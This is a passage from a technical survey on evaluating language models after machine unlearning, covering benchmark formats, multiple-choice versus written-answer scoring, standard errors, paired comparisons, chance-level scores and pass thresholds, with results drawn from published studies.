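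The two moderately damaged models that pass even the stricter threshold are the Llama models after Adaptive-RMU. Perplexity rose by about 2% in each, while accuracy fell by 4.3 points in one and 5.1 in the other. A threshold low enough to reject them would also have rejected most of the models that methods other than ATU and RSV left almost unharmed in Ataee and Triantafillou's test.

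## How reasoning benchmark suites are built and scored

A benchmark suite scores each ability separately, whereas perplexity is computed from a single average over tokens. If the arithmetic score drops and the general knowledge score doesn't, an evaluator knows to look for damage in arithmetic, which they couldn't learn from a rise in perplexity from 8 to 9. Each question also has a known right answer, so a shift in probabilities that doesn't change the model's answer doesn't count as damage. However, a suite covers only the abilities its builders chose to include, and the scoring method can also hide losses.

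### What the common tasks ask

Eight benchmarks appear often in work on language models. The HellaSwag item below comes from its creators' description of the task, and the other items are invented in the style of their benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Sample item | What it mostly tests |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | A woman sits at a piano. Which of four endings comes next? (She sets her fingers on the keys.) | Everyday plausibility |
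| WinoGrande | The jug did not fit in the cupboard because the ___ was too small. Jug or cupboard? | Commonsense inference |
| ARC | Which form of energy do plants use to make sugar: sound, light, magnetic or nuclear? | School science |
| MMLU | Which nerve controls the diaphragm: vagus, phrenic, ulnar or optic? | Recall of academic and professional knowledge |
| GSM8K | A baker makes 12 trays of 8 rolls and sells 70 rolls. How many are left? (26) | Arithmetic in several steps |
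| MATH | How many positive integers below 100 are divisible by 6 but not by 4? (8) | Competition mathematics |
| HumanEval | Write a Python function that returns the longest word in a list. | Programming |
| IFEval | Describe Lisbon in three paragraphs without using a comma. | Following instructions |

GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval are the clearest tests of reasoning, because the model has to build a solution whose later steps depend on earlier ones. MMLU mostly tests recall, although some of its 57 subjects, such as mathematics, require calculation. ARC lies in between. Some of its questions need an inference, but a model that has memorised the relevant fact can often answer without it. IFEval tests little reasoning or recall, and a model could pass the Lisbon item even if all three of its paragraphs were false.

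HellaSwag needs only a short inference, but its wrong endings are unusually hard for machines to reject. Its predecessor, SWAG, took its situations from video captions and offered four continuations for each, according to *Pre-training Is (Almost) All You Need* (2020). For *HellaSwag* (2019), Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues used language models to write the wrong endings and other models to select the most deceptive ones. They wanted endings that people consider ridiculous but that models often misclassify as correct.

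### Comparing the probabilities of listed answers

The cheaper way of scoring needs no writing from the model. The evaluator supplies the question and every possible answer and looks up how probable the model finds each. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, give the score of answer $i$ as

$$\ell_i = \sum_{j} \ln p(a_{i,j} \mid x,\, a_{i,1},\dots,a_{i,j-1})$$

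where $x$ is the question and $a_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th token of the answer. The model's choice is the answer with the highest $\ell_i$. Since $\ell_i$ is minus the total log loss on that answer, this amounts to a perplexity test on a few very short texts, except that only their order matters.

Multiple-choice formats differ in which text is scored as the answer. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator scores the full text of each answer. In the lettered format, the prompt also lists all the answers with labels, and the evaluator scores only the letters A to D. In a hybrid format, the prompt lists the answers without labels, and the evaluator scores their full text.

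Scoring the full text of each answer favours short answers, because every additional token lowers $\ell_i$. Suppose the question is where the Colosseum stands. The model gives "Rome", a single token, a probability of 0.05, and each of the four tokens of "the city of Lyon" a probability of 0.4. The scores are −3.00 and −3.67, so Rome wins. Many evaluators correct for length by dividing by the number of characters. This gives −0.75 for Rome and −0.23 for Lyon, so the model now gets the question wrong. Another correction subtracts the log-probability of the answer without the question, so that an answer doesn't win just for being a common phrase.

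In the lettered format, uniform flattening doesn't change accuracy because each answer depends on a single token. Suppose the model gives A, the right answer, a probability of 0.60, and gives B, C and D 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. Mixing the model's distribution equally with the uniform distribution roughly halves all four probabilities, but A still ranks first.

Qian and colleagues compared accuracy with two other measures. The first is the right answer's share of the total probability given to the listed answers, which is 0.63 in this example both before and after mixing. The second is the probability of the right answer itself, which falls from 0.60 to 0.30. They found the second more useful than accuracy for small models early in pretraining, since it shows progress before the right answer overtakes the others. After unlearning, this sensitivity is a drawback because it causes the same false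 alarms that make perplexity hard to interpret.

Accuracy on listed answers has a worse flaw, which is that a model can score well even if it can't write a coherent answer. Suppose the correct answer is A, and an unlearned model gives A a probability of 0.0004, B, C and D 0.0001 each, and a comma the remaining 0.9993. The model is scored as correct, though it would write a comma if asked to respond. The score depends only on whether the right letter is more probable than the other three, so it doesn't measure whether the model can produce a sentence, keep to a train of thought or stop.

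### Checking a written answer

In some benchmarks, the model writes out its answer, often with greedy decoding, and the evaluator checks the result. For HumanEval, the evaluator runs the program against a set of tests. For GSM8K and MATH, a script extracts the final answer and compares it with the correct one. For IFEval, a script checks whether the response follows the instructions, which can involve counting paragraphs or looking for commas.

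Most questions have no such check. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, who develop a widely used library for running benchmarks, call this the key problem of the field in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024). The same idea can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising it are the models under test. Turning an open question into multiple choice avoids the problem, which helps to explain why the format is so common. The other options are to have a language model grade the answers, which has known flaws, or to pay experts, which is slow and expensive.

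*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that comparing probabilities is more common for base models, which have not learned to reply in a question-and-answer format, while checking written answers is standard after post-training. It also warns that formatting should not limit a model's score, and that few tests achieve this. If a model solves the baker's problem but writes "twenty-six" where the script requires a numeral, it scores zero. A lower score on written answers can therefore mean that the model reasons less well, no longer formats its answers as required, or does not finish them.

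Question format also affects scores on multiple-choice benchmarks. Biderman and colleagues tested five pretrained models on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, in two formats. Falcon-7B scored 40.2% when they compared full answers and 25.9%, about chance level, when they compared letters. Mistral-7B did better with letters, scoring 72.4% compared with 50.1% for full answers. Falcon had evidently learned some of the science but couldn't express it as a letter. If unlearning damaged the link between answers and letters, a model's score could likewise drop to chance level even with its knowledge intact.

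Comparing a model before and after unlearning requires the same prompts and the same code for both checkpoints. MMLU scores also change by several points depending on whether one averages over all questions or over the 57 subjects.

### Six tasks after unlearning

DUSK, a benchmark by Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), shows what can be learned from separate scores. It consists of five documents about 120 invented professors. Half of the professors appear in every document, and each of the others appears in only one. Unlearning should remove the information unique to one document and keep what also appears in the other four. Since the facts are invented, Jeung and colleagues could train a Llama-3-8B model on those four documents alone and use it as the reference.

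They applied nine methods to a model trained on all five documents and measured general capability on six tasks. Besides MMLU, ARC-Challenge and GSM8K, these were TriviaQA (short factual answers), TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions, as multiple choice) and BBQ (social bias). The table leaves out BBQ and three of the methods, but the averages cover all six tasks:

| Model | GSM8K (%) | TruthfulQA (%) | MMLU (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) | TriviaQA (%) | Six-task average (%) |
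|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 26.8 | 26.7 | 54.0 | 51.3 | 54.4 | 40.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 12.5 | 26.4 | 52.1 | 50.3 | 53.0 | 37.5 |
| NPO | 23.3 | 25.2 | 53.3 | 50.7 | 54.6 | 39.5 |
| NPO with retain loss | 16.3 | 25.1 | 51.4 | 50.3 | 53.7 | 37.8 |
| RMU | 28.1 | 23.3 | 52.2 | 50.0 | 53.5 | 39.1 |
| Task vector | 26.7 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 51.0 | 55.5 | 40.3 |
| TAU | 11.2 | 20.2 | 50.6 | 47.3 | 52.7 | 35.8 |

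The task vector method trains the model further on the forget set and then subtracts the resulting change from the weights. TAU does the same after a round of gradient ascent on the passages the model has memorised best.

In Jeung and colleagues' results, seven of the nine methods lowered the GSM8K score by at least 3.6 points, and gradient ascent cut it by more than half. These losses are hard to see in the average across tasks. After gradient ascent, the average was only 3 points below the reference, and GSM8K accounts for about four fifths of that difference. Jeung and colleagues describe performance as relatively stable for most methods and single out TAU for its losses on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. This fits the averages and most of the individual tasks, but not GSM8K.

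GSM8K is also the only one of the six tasks that requires a worked solution. TriviaQA requires a short written answer, and its score never fell by more than 1.7 points, so the need to generate text apparently doesn't explain the drop on GSM8K. The pattern fits the earlier argument that small errors build up over many steps, although GSM8K solutions are short compared with a reasoning model's chains of thought. The gradient ascent model lost an average of only 0.8 points on the other five tasks, so a suite without GSM8K would have shown little damage.

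Retain losses did not protect GSM8K scores consistently. Adding ordinary training on the retained documents to gradient ascent raised the score from 12.5% to 19.9%. Adding it to NPO coincided with a lower score, but that run took four passes over the data instead of three. RMU's good GSM8K result also calls for some caution, because RMU forgot the least. On questions about the professors it was meant to forget, its answers still scored 55.1 for overlap with the correct ones, compared with 24.3 after gradient ascent and 5.2 for the retrained model.

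None of the six tasks revealed much of the damage to knowledge close to the unlearning target. The unlearned models should have kept the facts that the forgotten document shared with the other documents, but they scored between 33.5 and 74.0 on those facts, compared with 98.3 for the reference model.

Multiple-choice tasks do detect damage once it is severe enough. Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, made models forget real people, one at a time, and tested them on seven tasks that they sort by ability:

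- linguistic reasoning: HellaSwag and LAMBADA;
- commonsense: WinoGrande and COPA, which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event;
- scientific reasoning: the two parts of ARC and PubMedQA, which has yes, no or maybe questions about medical research.

Gradient ascent on Wikipedia articles lowered Mistral-7B's average from 62.2% to 45.0%. Random guessing would score about 30% on this mixture, so the model lost roughly half of its advantage over chance. NPO lowered the average to 57.1%. Yamashita and colleagues' own method unlearns statements that the model generates about the person, and with NPO as its loss it kept the average at 59.9%. All seven tasks require only a choice or a single word, so even a score close to the original would be weak evidence of how well these models write or solve longer problems.

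### Measuring repetition and wins against the original

Some researchers add two tests of free text to assess writing quality. In *Learning What to Forget*, Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) ran each unlearned model on the instructions in AlpacaEval, a collection of varied everyday requests. They then measured how repetitive the responses were and how often a judge preferred them to those of the original model.

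Their repetition score uses the frequencies of word pairs and triples in the responses. One common way to turn these into a number is the entropy

$$H_n = -\sum_{g} f(g)\,\log_2 f(g)$$

where $f(g)$ is the share of all sequences of $n$ words that are the sequence $g$. A text with 100 different word pairs, each occurring once, has an entropy of 6.6 bits for $n = 2$. A text that alternates between two words has only two pairs and an entropy of about 1 bit, and endless repetition of one word gives zero. Lower scores therefore mean more repetition.

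For the win rate, another language model sees both responses without knowing which is which and rates each from 1 to 10. With $W$ wins for the unlearned model, $L$ losses and $T$ ties,

$$\text{win rate} = 100 \times \frac{W + 0.5\,T}{W + L + T}$$

so a model as good as the original scores about 50. Yüce and colleagues scored MMLU by comparing the four options. These are some of their results for a Llama model with 8 billion weights after unlearning a tenth of TOFU, and for the smaller Phi-3-Mini after unlearning ten real people:

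| Model and method | MMLU (%) | Repetition score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 66.6 | 546 | 50.0 |
| Llama, RMU | 65.3 | 540 | 50.5 |
| Llama, JensUn | 65.3 | 236 | 11.0 |
| Llama, DPO | 64.3 | 533 | 38.5 |
| Phi-3, original | 70.1 | 529 | 50.0 |
| Phi-3, NPO | 68.1 | 543 | 33.5 |
| Phi-3, JensUn | 70.2 | 523 | 46.5 |

JensUn replaces the usual forget and retain losses with a bounded measure of the distance between two distributions. The Llama model had the same MMLU score after JensUn as after RMU. But the RMU model wrote about as well as the original, while the JensUn model repeated itself so much that it almost never won a comparison. JensUn also had the best forgetting score on TOFU, so a developer who looked only at forgetting and MMLU might well have chosen it. JensUn didn't cause this problem on Phi-3, which suggests that the collapse came from that particular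 run or its settings and that evaluators can't vouch for a method on the basis of one run.

The repetition score misses other kinds of bad writing. Phi-3's responses were slightly more varied after NPO than before, yet they lost about two thirds of the comparisons. The Llama model's responses also often lost after DPO, which here trains a model to prefer a refusal to its original answer, even though they were not repetitive.

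Win rates are also imperfect because they depend on the judge's preferences, and Yüce and colleagues ran each final evaluation only once. One method reached a win rate of 60.0 on TOFU, which is more likely to be noise or a side effect of the extra training than a sign that forgetting fictional authors makes a model more helpful. A drop to 11 is large enough to show that a model has become less helpful.

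### When the verdict depends on the format

In Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, the conclusion about a method changed with the way the model had to answer. They compared Zephyr-7B with versions unlearned by RMU and by NPO, using 100 WMDP questions from each of the three fields. For every question, they searched for the shortest added text that would make the model give the correct answer, and they counted a success if that text was short enough. They defined "giving the correct answer" in three ways:

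| Requirement | Result after unlearning |
|---|---|
| The right letter is more probable than the other three | Slightly fewer successes with both methods |
| The right letter is more probable than any other token | Far fewer successes with both methods |
| The model writes out the right answer | Mostly fewer successes with RMU, but more with NPO than before unlearning |

A related test added a 100-token prefix that a search algorithm had tuned to recover forgotten knowledge. Accuracy on the biology questions reached 53.9% when scored by comparing answer letters, but only 26.3% when scored by checking what the model wrote.

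These questions cover knowledge that the models were supposed to lose, so the results don't measure general capability, but evaluators use the same scoring rules for MMLU and ARC. The first two rows differ because many models still ranked the right letter above the other three but would have written something other than that letter.

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, found the same dependence in knowledge that models were supposed to keep. They made two models forget well-known people and measured the probability of the correct answer to questions about retained facts. The fill-in and multiple-choice questions ask about the same facts. The table shows the relative change after unlearning:

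| Model and method | Open question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, gradient ascent | −8% | −21% | −8% |
| Llama-3-8B, NPO | −6% | −21% | −7% |
| Llama-3-8B, refusal training | −48% | −29% | −5% |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | −33% | −20% | −1% |
| Mistral-7B, gradient ascent | −16% | −16% | −1% |
| Mistral-7B, NPO | −27% | −32% | −1% |
| Mistral-7B, refusal training | −13% | −35% | −12% |
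| Mistral-7B, DPO | −16% | −29% | −11% |

On Llama, DPO was the least harmful of the four methods when measured by multiple choice, but the second most harmful when measured by open questions. On Mistral, NPO appeared almost harmless in multiple choice, but the probability of the same facts in fill-in questions fell by a third. Multiple choice understates the harm of different methods on the two models, so an evaluator can't correct for this with a fixed adjustment.

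Because these figures are probabilities, flattening alone could explain part of the losses. The benchmarks Ye and colleagues also ran suggest it doesn't explain all of them. Refusal training and DPO hardly affected scores on MMLU and TruthfulQA, which were both multiple choice, but scores dropped significantly on TriviaQA, where the model has to write the answer. The models sometimes refused questions that had nothing to do with the people they were meant to forget. This may explain the difference, since a model can't refuse when the evaluator only compares the probabilities of four letters.

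A good score on multiple-choice questions shows only that the model still ranks the listed answers well. The gap between this score and general capability is wider for reasoning models. In the RMU experiments, checkpoints with nearly equal MMLU scores solved anywhere from a quarter to nine tenths of MATH-500. A suite used to decide whether a model is fit for use needs tasks in which the model writes its own solutions, and a few hundred ordinary requests to catch refusals and loops.

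It also helps to test both checkpoints on the same questions with listed answers and with written answers. If accuracy after unlearning falls from 66% to 65% on listed answers but from 64% to 41% on written answers, the model has probably kept the knowledge but lost some of its ability to write out the answer. If both scores fall, the evaluator can repeat the listed questions in the cloze format to check whether the model has only lost the ability to match answers to their letters. If only written answers get worse, reading a few dozen failures will usually show whether the model refused, repeated itself or made a mistake in the working.

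## How to read benchmark differences and combine them with perplexity

Even a benchmark suite with well-chosen tasks can mislead, because scores depend partly on chance and some cannot fall even when a model is badly damaged. Both problems affect perplexity less, so it is worth measuring both perplexity and benchmark scores.

### The standard error of a score

A benchmark contains only some of the questions that its builders could have written, and a model would score slightly differently on another selection. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it for right-or-wrong questions as

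$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the share of correct answers and $n$ the number of questions. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a model that solves 45% of them has a standard error of 3.9 points. The difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 5.5 points, because both runs contribute. Differences of up to twice the standard error, here 11 points, are usually compatible with chance.

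Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, unlearned TOFU authors from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using SimNPO, with and without an extra loss term that pushes the activations for forgotten text away from those for retained text. With the extra term, the model solved 68 HumanEval problems instead of 74, a fall of 3.7 points or 0.67 standard errors. On a programming benchmark three times as large, it scored only 0.6 points lower. Eight of the 13 measures improved, but no difference with a known standard error exceeded 1.2 standard errors, so they described general capability as preserved rather than improved.

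For programming, even "preserved" slightly overstates the result. The 95% confidence interval for the HumanEval difference runs from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 7, so the test could easily have missed a serious loss. The comparison is also between two unlearned models, so it doesn't measure how SimNPO changed the original model.

The same calculation applies to the earlier results on reasoning models. After RMU, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 20 points on AIME 2024 and 21 points on MATH-500. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so if each score came from a single run, the drop there would be 1.6 standard errors, compared with about nine on MATH-500. Almost all the evidence of damage therefore comes from MATH-500.

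The simple formula assumes that questions are independent. In the reading test DROP, 9,622 questions share 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Accounting for this grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 in Miller's data. Such underestimates seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

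### Comparing the same questions before and after

An unlearned model is an altered copy of the original and usually gets most of the same questions right. Comparing the two models question by question removes the luck they share. If $b$ answers change from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right, the accuracy changes by $(c-b)/n$, with a standard error of

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

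Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to $b+c$. A net loss of six HumanEval problems can therefore be strong or weak evidence:

| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change (points) | Standard error (points) | Change ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | −3.7 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 10 | −3.7 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| 43 | 37 | −3.7 | 5.4 | 0.7 |

The difference in the last row is about as uncertain as a difference between two independent runs. The totals of 74 and 68 alone don't determine which row applies, so evaluators should publish the result for every question.

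When a model samples its answers, it may also solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separated this noise from the luck of which questions the test contains, and estimated how much each remedy helps on HumanEval for typical pairs of models that score about 50%:

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference (points) | Difference needed for p < 0.05 (points) |
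|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Sampling at temperature zero also removes the variation between runs, but Miller advises against it because it changes the behaviour being tested and can make the score depend more on the choice of questions. For multiple-choice questions, Miller suggests scoring the probability of the right answer instead. After unlearning, however, this would count a flatter probability distribution over the answers as damage, even if the right answer were still the most likely.

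An evaluator can work out before testing how small a loss a benchmark is likely to detect. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) recommends doing this for quantized models. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection, the standard approximation is

$$\text{smallest detectable difference} \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the share of questions on which one model is right and the other wrong. If $d$ is 10%, the smallest detectable difference is 6.9 points on HumanEval and 2.4 points on the 1,319 problems of GSM8K.

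The share $d$ can be much larger than the change in accuracy. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) collected 1,707 comparisons from published results and found that the median share of changed answers was about five times the median change in accuracy. In one case, two models differed by only 0.58 points in accuracy although 17.66% of the answers had changed. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that does this kind of paired analysis and also handles groups of related questions.

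None of these errors includes the variation between unlearning runs. When Tang and Khanna repeated SimNPO with three random seeds, their combined score for forgetting and utility stayed between 0.688 and 0.692. Compression can be much less stable. In five of eight comparisons in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, using a different sample of text to tune the compression changed which model scored higher.

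### Scores that start at chance

A model that is already guessing has almost nothing to lose on a multiple-choice test. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting-MarI*, trained GPT-2 Large further on a Harry Potter novel and then unlearned a tenth of the book's sentences. Plain gradient ascent ruined the model, but its MMLU score went up:

| Measure | Original | After further training | After gradient ascent | Guessing |
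|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText (bits per byte) | 0.841 | 0.925 | 26.895 | 8 |
| MMLU (%) | 23 | 23 | 25 | 25 |
| ARC-Challenge (%) | 22 | 23 | 22 | 25 |
| ARC-Easy (%) | 53 | 46 | 24 | 25 |
| HellaSwag (%) | 36 | 36 | 25 | 25 |
| PIQA (%) | 70 | 66 | 53 | 50 |

Bits per byte is the total log loss in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes, so it doesn't depend on how many tokens the text is split into. A model that gave all 256 possible bytes equal probability would score 8. After gradient ascent, the model therefore predicted text much worse than uniform guessing would.

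Perplexity revealed this damage, but MMLU could not because GPT-2 Large had never been able to answer its questions. Better-chosen benchmarks would also have revealed it, since the model's scores on ARC-Easy, HellaSwag and PIQA all fell to about chance. Xu and colleagues note that gradient ascent had the best MMLU score of all the methods they compared, and call for checking perplexity or a similar measure alongside benchmarks.

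Perplexity is harder to interpret in another of their experiments, which used gradient difference to make the model forget sentences about Hermione, Snape and Ron, one character after another. At the last step, WikiText perplexity rose from 62 to 61,550, but ARC-Easy accuracy fell only from 43.1% to 42.8%. In another Harry Potter book, the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction was correct fell from 33.2% to 31.7%. Very large losses on a few tokens could explain why perplexity rose so much more than accuracy fell, although the other book also resembles the retain set more closely than WikiText does.

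Papers sometimes present a chance-level score as a success. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (2025) reports MMLU accuracy of 0% after gradient ascent, 21% after gradient difference and 26% after its own method, and presents the last figure as the best preservation of utility. That figure shows only that the model did about as well as guessing. The 0% score probably means the gradient ascent model gave no usable answers.

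A simple remedy is to report how much of its advantage over guessing a model has kept:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\text{accuracy after}-\text{chance level}}{\text{accuracy before}-\text{chance level}}$$

On four-option questions, where chance is 25%, a model that falls from 66% to 58% keeps 80% of its advantage over chance, while one that falls from 33% to 25% keeps none, although both lost 8 points. This ratio becomes unreliable when the original model scores only slightly above chance, so such a task should not be in the suite.

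### Averages, easy tasks and leaked questions

*FALCON* (2025) gives MMLU scores by subject for Yi-6B-Chat before and after unlearning the hazardous knowledge in WMDP. Accuracy rose by 3.0 points in European history and fell by 4.9 points in logical fallacies. Both changes are within about one standard error, so neither is good evidence that an ability changed. The overall score fell by only 1.6 points, from 61.9% to 60.3%, but this is 2.8 standard errors even without pairing. A small drop in an average over many questions can be stronger evidence of a real change than a larger change in one subject. Chance alone would move about three of the 57 subjects by more than two standard errors.

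Part of a fall in the average may also be intended, unless the evaluator leaves out the subjects close to WMDP, as Ataee and Triantafillou did.

A test that the original model scores close to 100% on can also hide damage. Suppose the model makes an error in 0.2% of reasoning steps and never corrects itself, and unlearning doubles the error rate. On five-step problems, its accuracy falls from 99% to 98%, which most evaluators would ignore. On 250-step problems, it falls from 61% to 37%. As models improve, evaluators need to replace easy tasks with harder ones, or they will measure only damage severe enough to affect the easiest questions.

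A model can also score higher on a benchmark because it saw some of the questions in training. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) removed MMLU questions that a model appeared to have memorised and calculated accuracy on the rest. The largest drop was in anatomy, where Qwen-7B's accuracy fell by 35.4%. The method is inexact, and it flagged many questions on moral scenarios, probably because they all use the same few answer options, which a model can reproduce without having memorised the question.

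Using the same questions before and after unlearning doesn't remove this problem. Unlearning could disrupt the recall of memorised answers, lowering the score even if the model can still solve new problems. Or the model could keep reciting answers it can no longer work out. Comparing the change in score on suspect questions with the change on newly written ones would help tell these cases apart.

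### A few collapsed models among many

*Crossing the Margin Cliff* shows why evaluators should report exceptions individually. It proposes Margin Calibration, a short round of further training that makes it harder to restore what a model has forgotten. The experiments applied it after 14 unlearning methods to Llama models of three sizes. Before this extra step, MMLU accuracy was within 2 points of the original in 41 of the 42 unlearned models. These are some of the scores before and after the extra step:

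| Unlearning method | 1B model (%) | 3B model (%) | 8B model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 47.7 → 44.2 | 61.8 → 61.6 | 66.7 → 65.4 |
| RMU | 46.8 → 26.8 | 59.7 → 60.1 | 65.8 → 64.3 |
| SAMNPO | 47.5 → 25.6 | 61.7 → 58.0 | 66.6 → 65.7 |
| CRNPO | 48.0 → 28.7 | 61.6 → 56.4 | 67.1 → 56.9 |
| JensUn | 47.9 → 44.5 | 61.4 → 42.8 | 66.9 → 23.5 |

At the largest size, 11 of the 14 models lost less than 3 MMLU points, and the other three lost 5, 10 and 43. The mean loss of 5.3 points would suggest moderate damage everywhere, and the median of 1.6 would hide the 43-point loss. Tests on a smaller model would not have predicted that loss, because JensUn was nearly intact at the smallest size and fell below chance at the largest, while RMU collapsed only at the smallest. The paper presents MMLU as a check "with named exceptions", which is more useful than an average.

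Some of the damage also did not show up in MMLU scores. In the smallest models, average utility on TOFU fell from 0.27 to 0.11, including in models that lost only a few points on MMLU. The study's own software produced the 0.27, while TOFU's official software gave 0.44 for the same unlearned models. That difference is larger than the drop from 0.27 to 0.11, so scores are comparable only if they come from the same software.

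### A combined procedure

Each measure compensates for some weakness of the others. A practical order, starting with the cheapest tests, is the following:

1. Choose the tasks before unlearning. Keep those on which the original model scores well above chance and clearly below full marks, and calculate the smallest loss that each can detect. This removes tests that could not reveal damage.
2. Test the original model twice with different random seeds. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses such a null test. If two runs of the same model appear to differ significantly, the error bars are too small or the software has a fault.
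3. Measure log loss on text graded by its distance from the target, including text unlike the retain set. This catches collapse and shows how far damage spreads. The median change across passages, reported with the mean, reveals whether a few passages caused the increase.
4. Measure the KL divergence from the original model on unrelated prompts. It picks up changes that cancel in the average log loss, but doesn't separate harmful changes from harmless ones.
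5. Run multiple-choice tasks to check knowledge, leaving out subjects that the model was supposed to forget. Flattened probabilities rarely change these answers.
6. Have the model write solutions to mathematics and programming problems, and answer ordinary requests. This catches errors that build up over many steps, as well as refusals, loops and unfinished answers, which the evaluator should count separately.
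7. Compare the models question by question, and report the change and its standard error for every task. List the worst results instead of giving only an average.
8. Repeat the tests on a comparison model, to separate the effects of unlearning from those of other changes.

The best comparison model is one retrained without the forget set, which Ren and colleagues treat as the ideal result of unlearning. The experiment with GPT-2 Large shows how much the choice of comparison matters. The original model had a word-level perplexity of 22.6 on WikiText. Further training on the novel raised it to 30.8, and unlearning with Xu and colleagues' own method then lowered it to 29.9. The unlearned model's perplexity was 32% higher than the original's, but the earlier training caused the whole increase. It was only 4% higher than that of the model retrained without the forget set, which had a perplexity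 of 28.7.

If retraining would take too much compute, the evaluator can randomly change the original weights until log loss rises as much as it did after unlearning. If the unlearned model's GSM8K score drops far more than the randomly edited model's, unlearning has probably damaged mathematics in particular. Christ and colleagues used a similar control, removing the same number of weights at random. Several random edits are better than one, since a single edit could be unusually harmful or harmless.

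Some combinations of results have a likely explanation:

| Log loss | KL divergence | Multiple choice | Written solutions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | Unchanged | Unchanged | Flatter probabilities, or large losses on a few passages |
| Unchanged | Higher | Unchanged | Worse | Damage to a few decisive tokens, or to the model's ability to finish |
| Higher | Higher | Worse | Worse | Broad damage |
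| Unchanged | Near zero | Unchanged | Unchanged | Little or no damage, or unlearning that had no effect |

The last row is a reason to test forgetting at the same time, because a model that unlearning has barely changed will pass every test of general capability. In Ataee and Triantafillou's experiments, some methods changed the models so little that they count as "no-op" results.

### Pass thresholds

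Some researchers set a minimum benchmark score. Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, describe an unlearning competition with 24 teams. To qualify for the main ranking, a 7-billion-parameter model had to score above 37.1% on MMLU, which was 75% of its score before unlearning. The final score was the average of three measures: forgetting, resistance to a test of whether the model had seen a text in training, and MMLU accuracy. Team SHA256 had the highest final score, 0.711 against 0.706 for the winner, but did not qualify because its model scored only 27.5% on MMLU. In *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), the team attributes the low MMLU score partly to overfitting on the final dataset, which was about twice the size of the public one.

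The threshold was still lenient. It implies a starting score of about 49.5%, so a model at the minimum would have kept 75% of its accuracy but only 49% of its advantage over guessing. Keeping 75% of that advantage would have required a score of 43.4%, which all of the official top five reached.

The organisers set no minimum MMLU score for the 1-billion-parameter model because it already scored close to chance. The five best entries in that ranking scored between 24.2% and 25.0%, so their scores contain almost no information about general capability. A minimum on an easier benchmark would have been more useful.

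Researchers use other thresholds during unlearning or when choosing a checkpoint. Xu and colleagues stopped training once next-token accuracy on validation text had fallen by more than 3%. Even the model with a perplexity of 2.13 billion met Doshi and Stickland's minimum scores on MMLU and MT-Bench.

A threshold on a measured score ignores the score's uncertainty. Accepting any loss that isn't statistically significant is worse, because smaller tests are less likely to detect a real loss. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* argues that a claim of equivalence needs a margin stated in advance and enough data to rule out a larger difference. In practice, a model passes if the 95% confidence interval for the paired difference excludes losses larger than the margin.

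Suppose this limit is 2 points and 10% of the answers change between right and wrong. On MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, a measured loss of 1 point has an interval from −1.5 to −0.5, and the model passes. On HumanEval, a model that solves the same number of problems as before has an interval from −4.8 to +4.8 and does not pass. The evaluator would need about 960 problems to rule out a loss of more than 2 points, even if the measured accuracy did not change.
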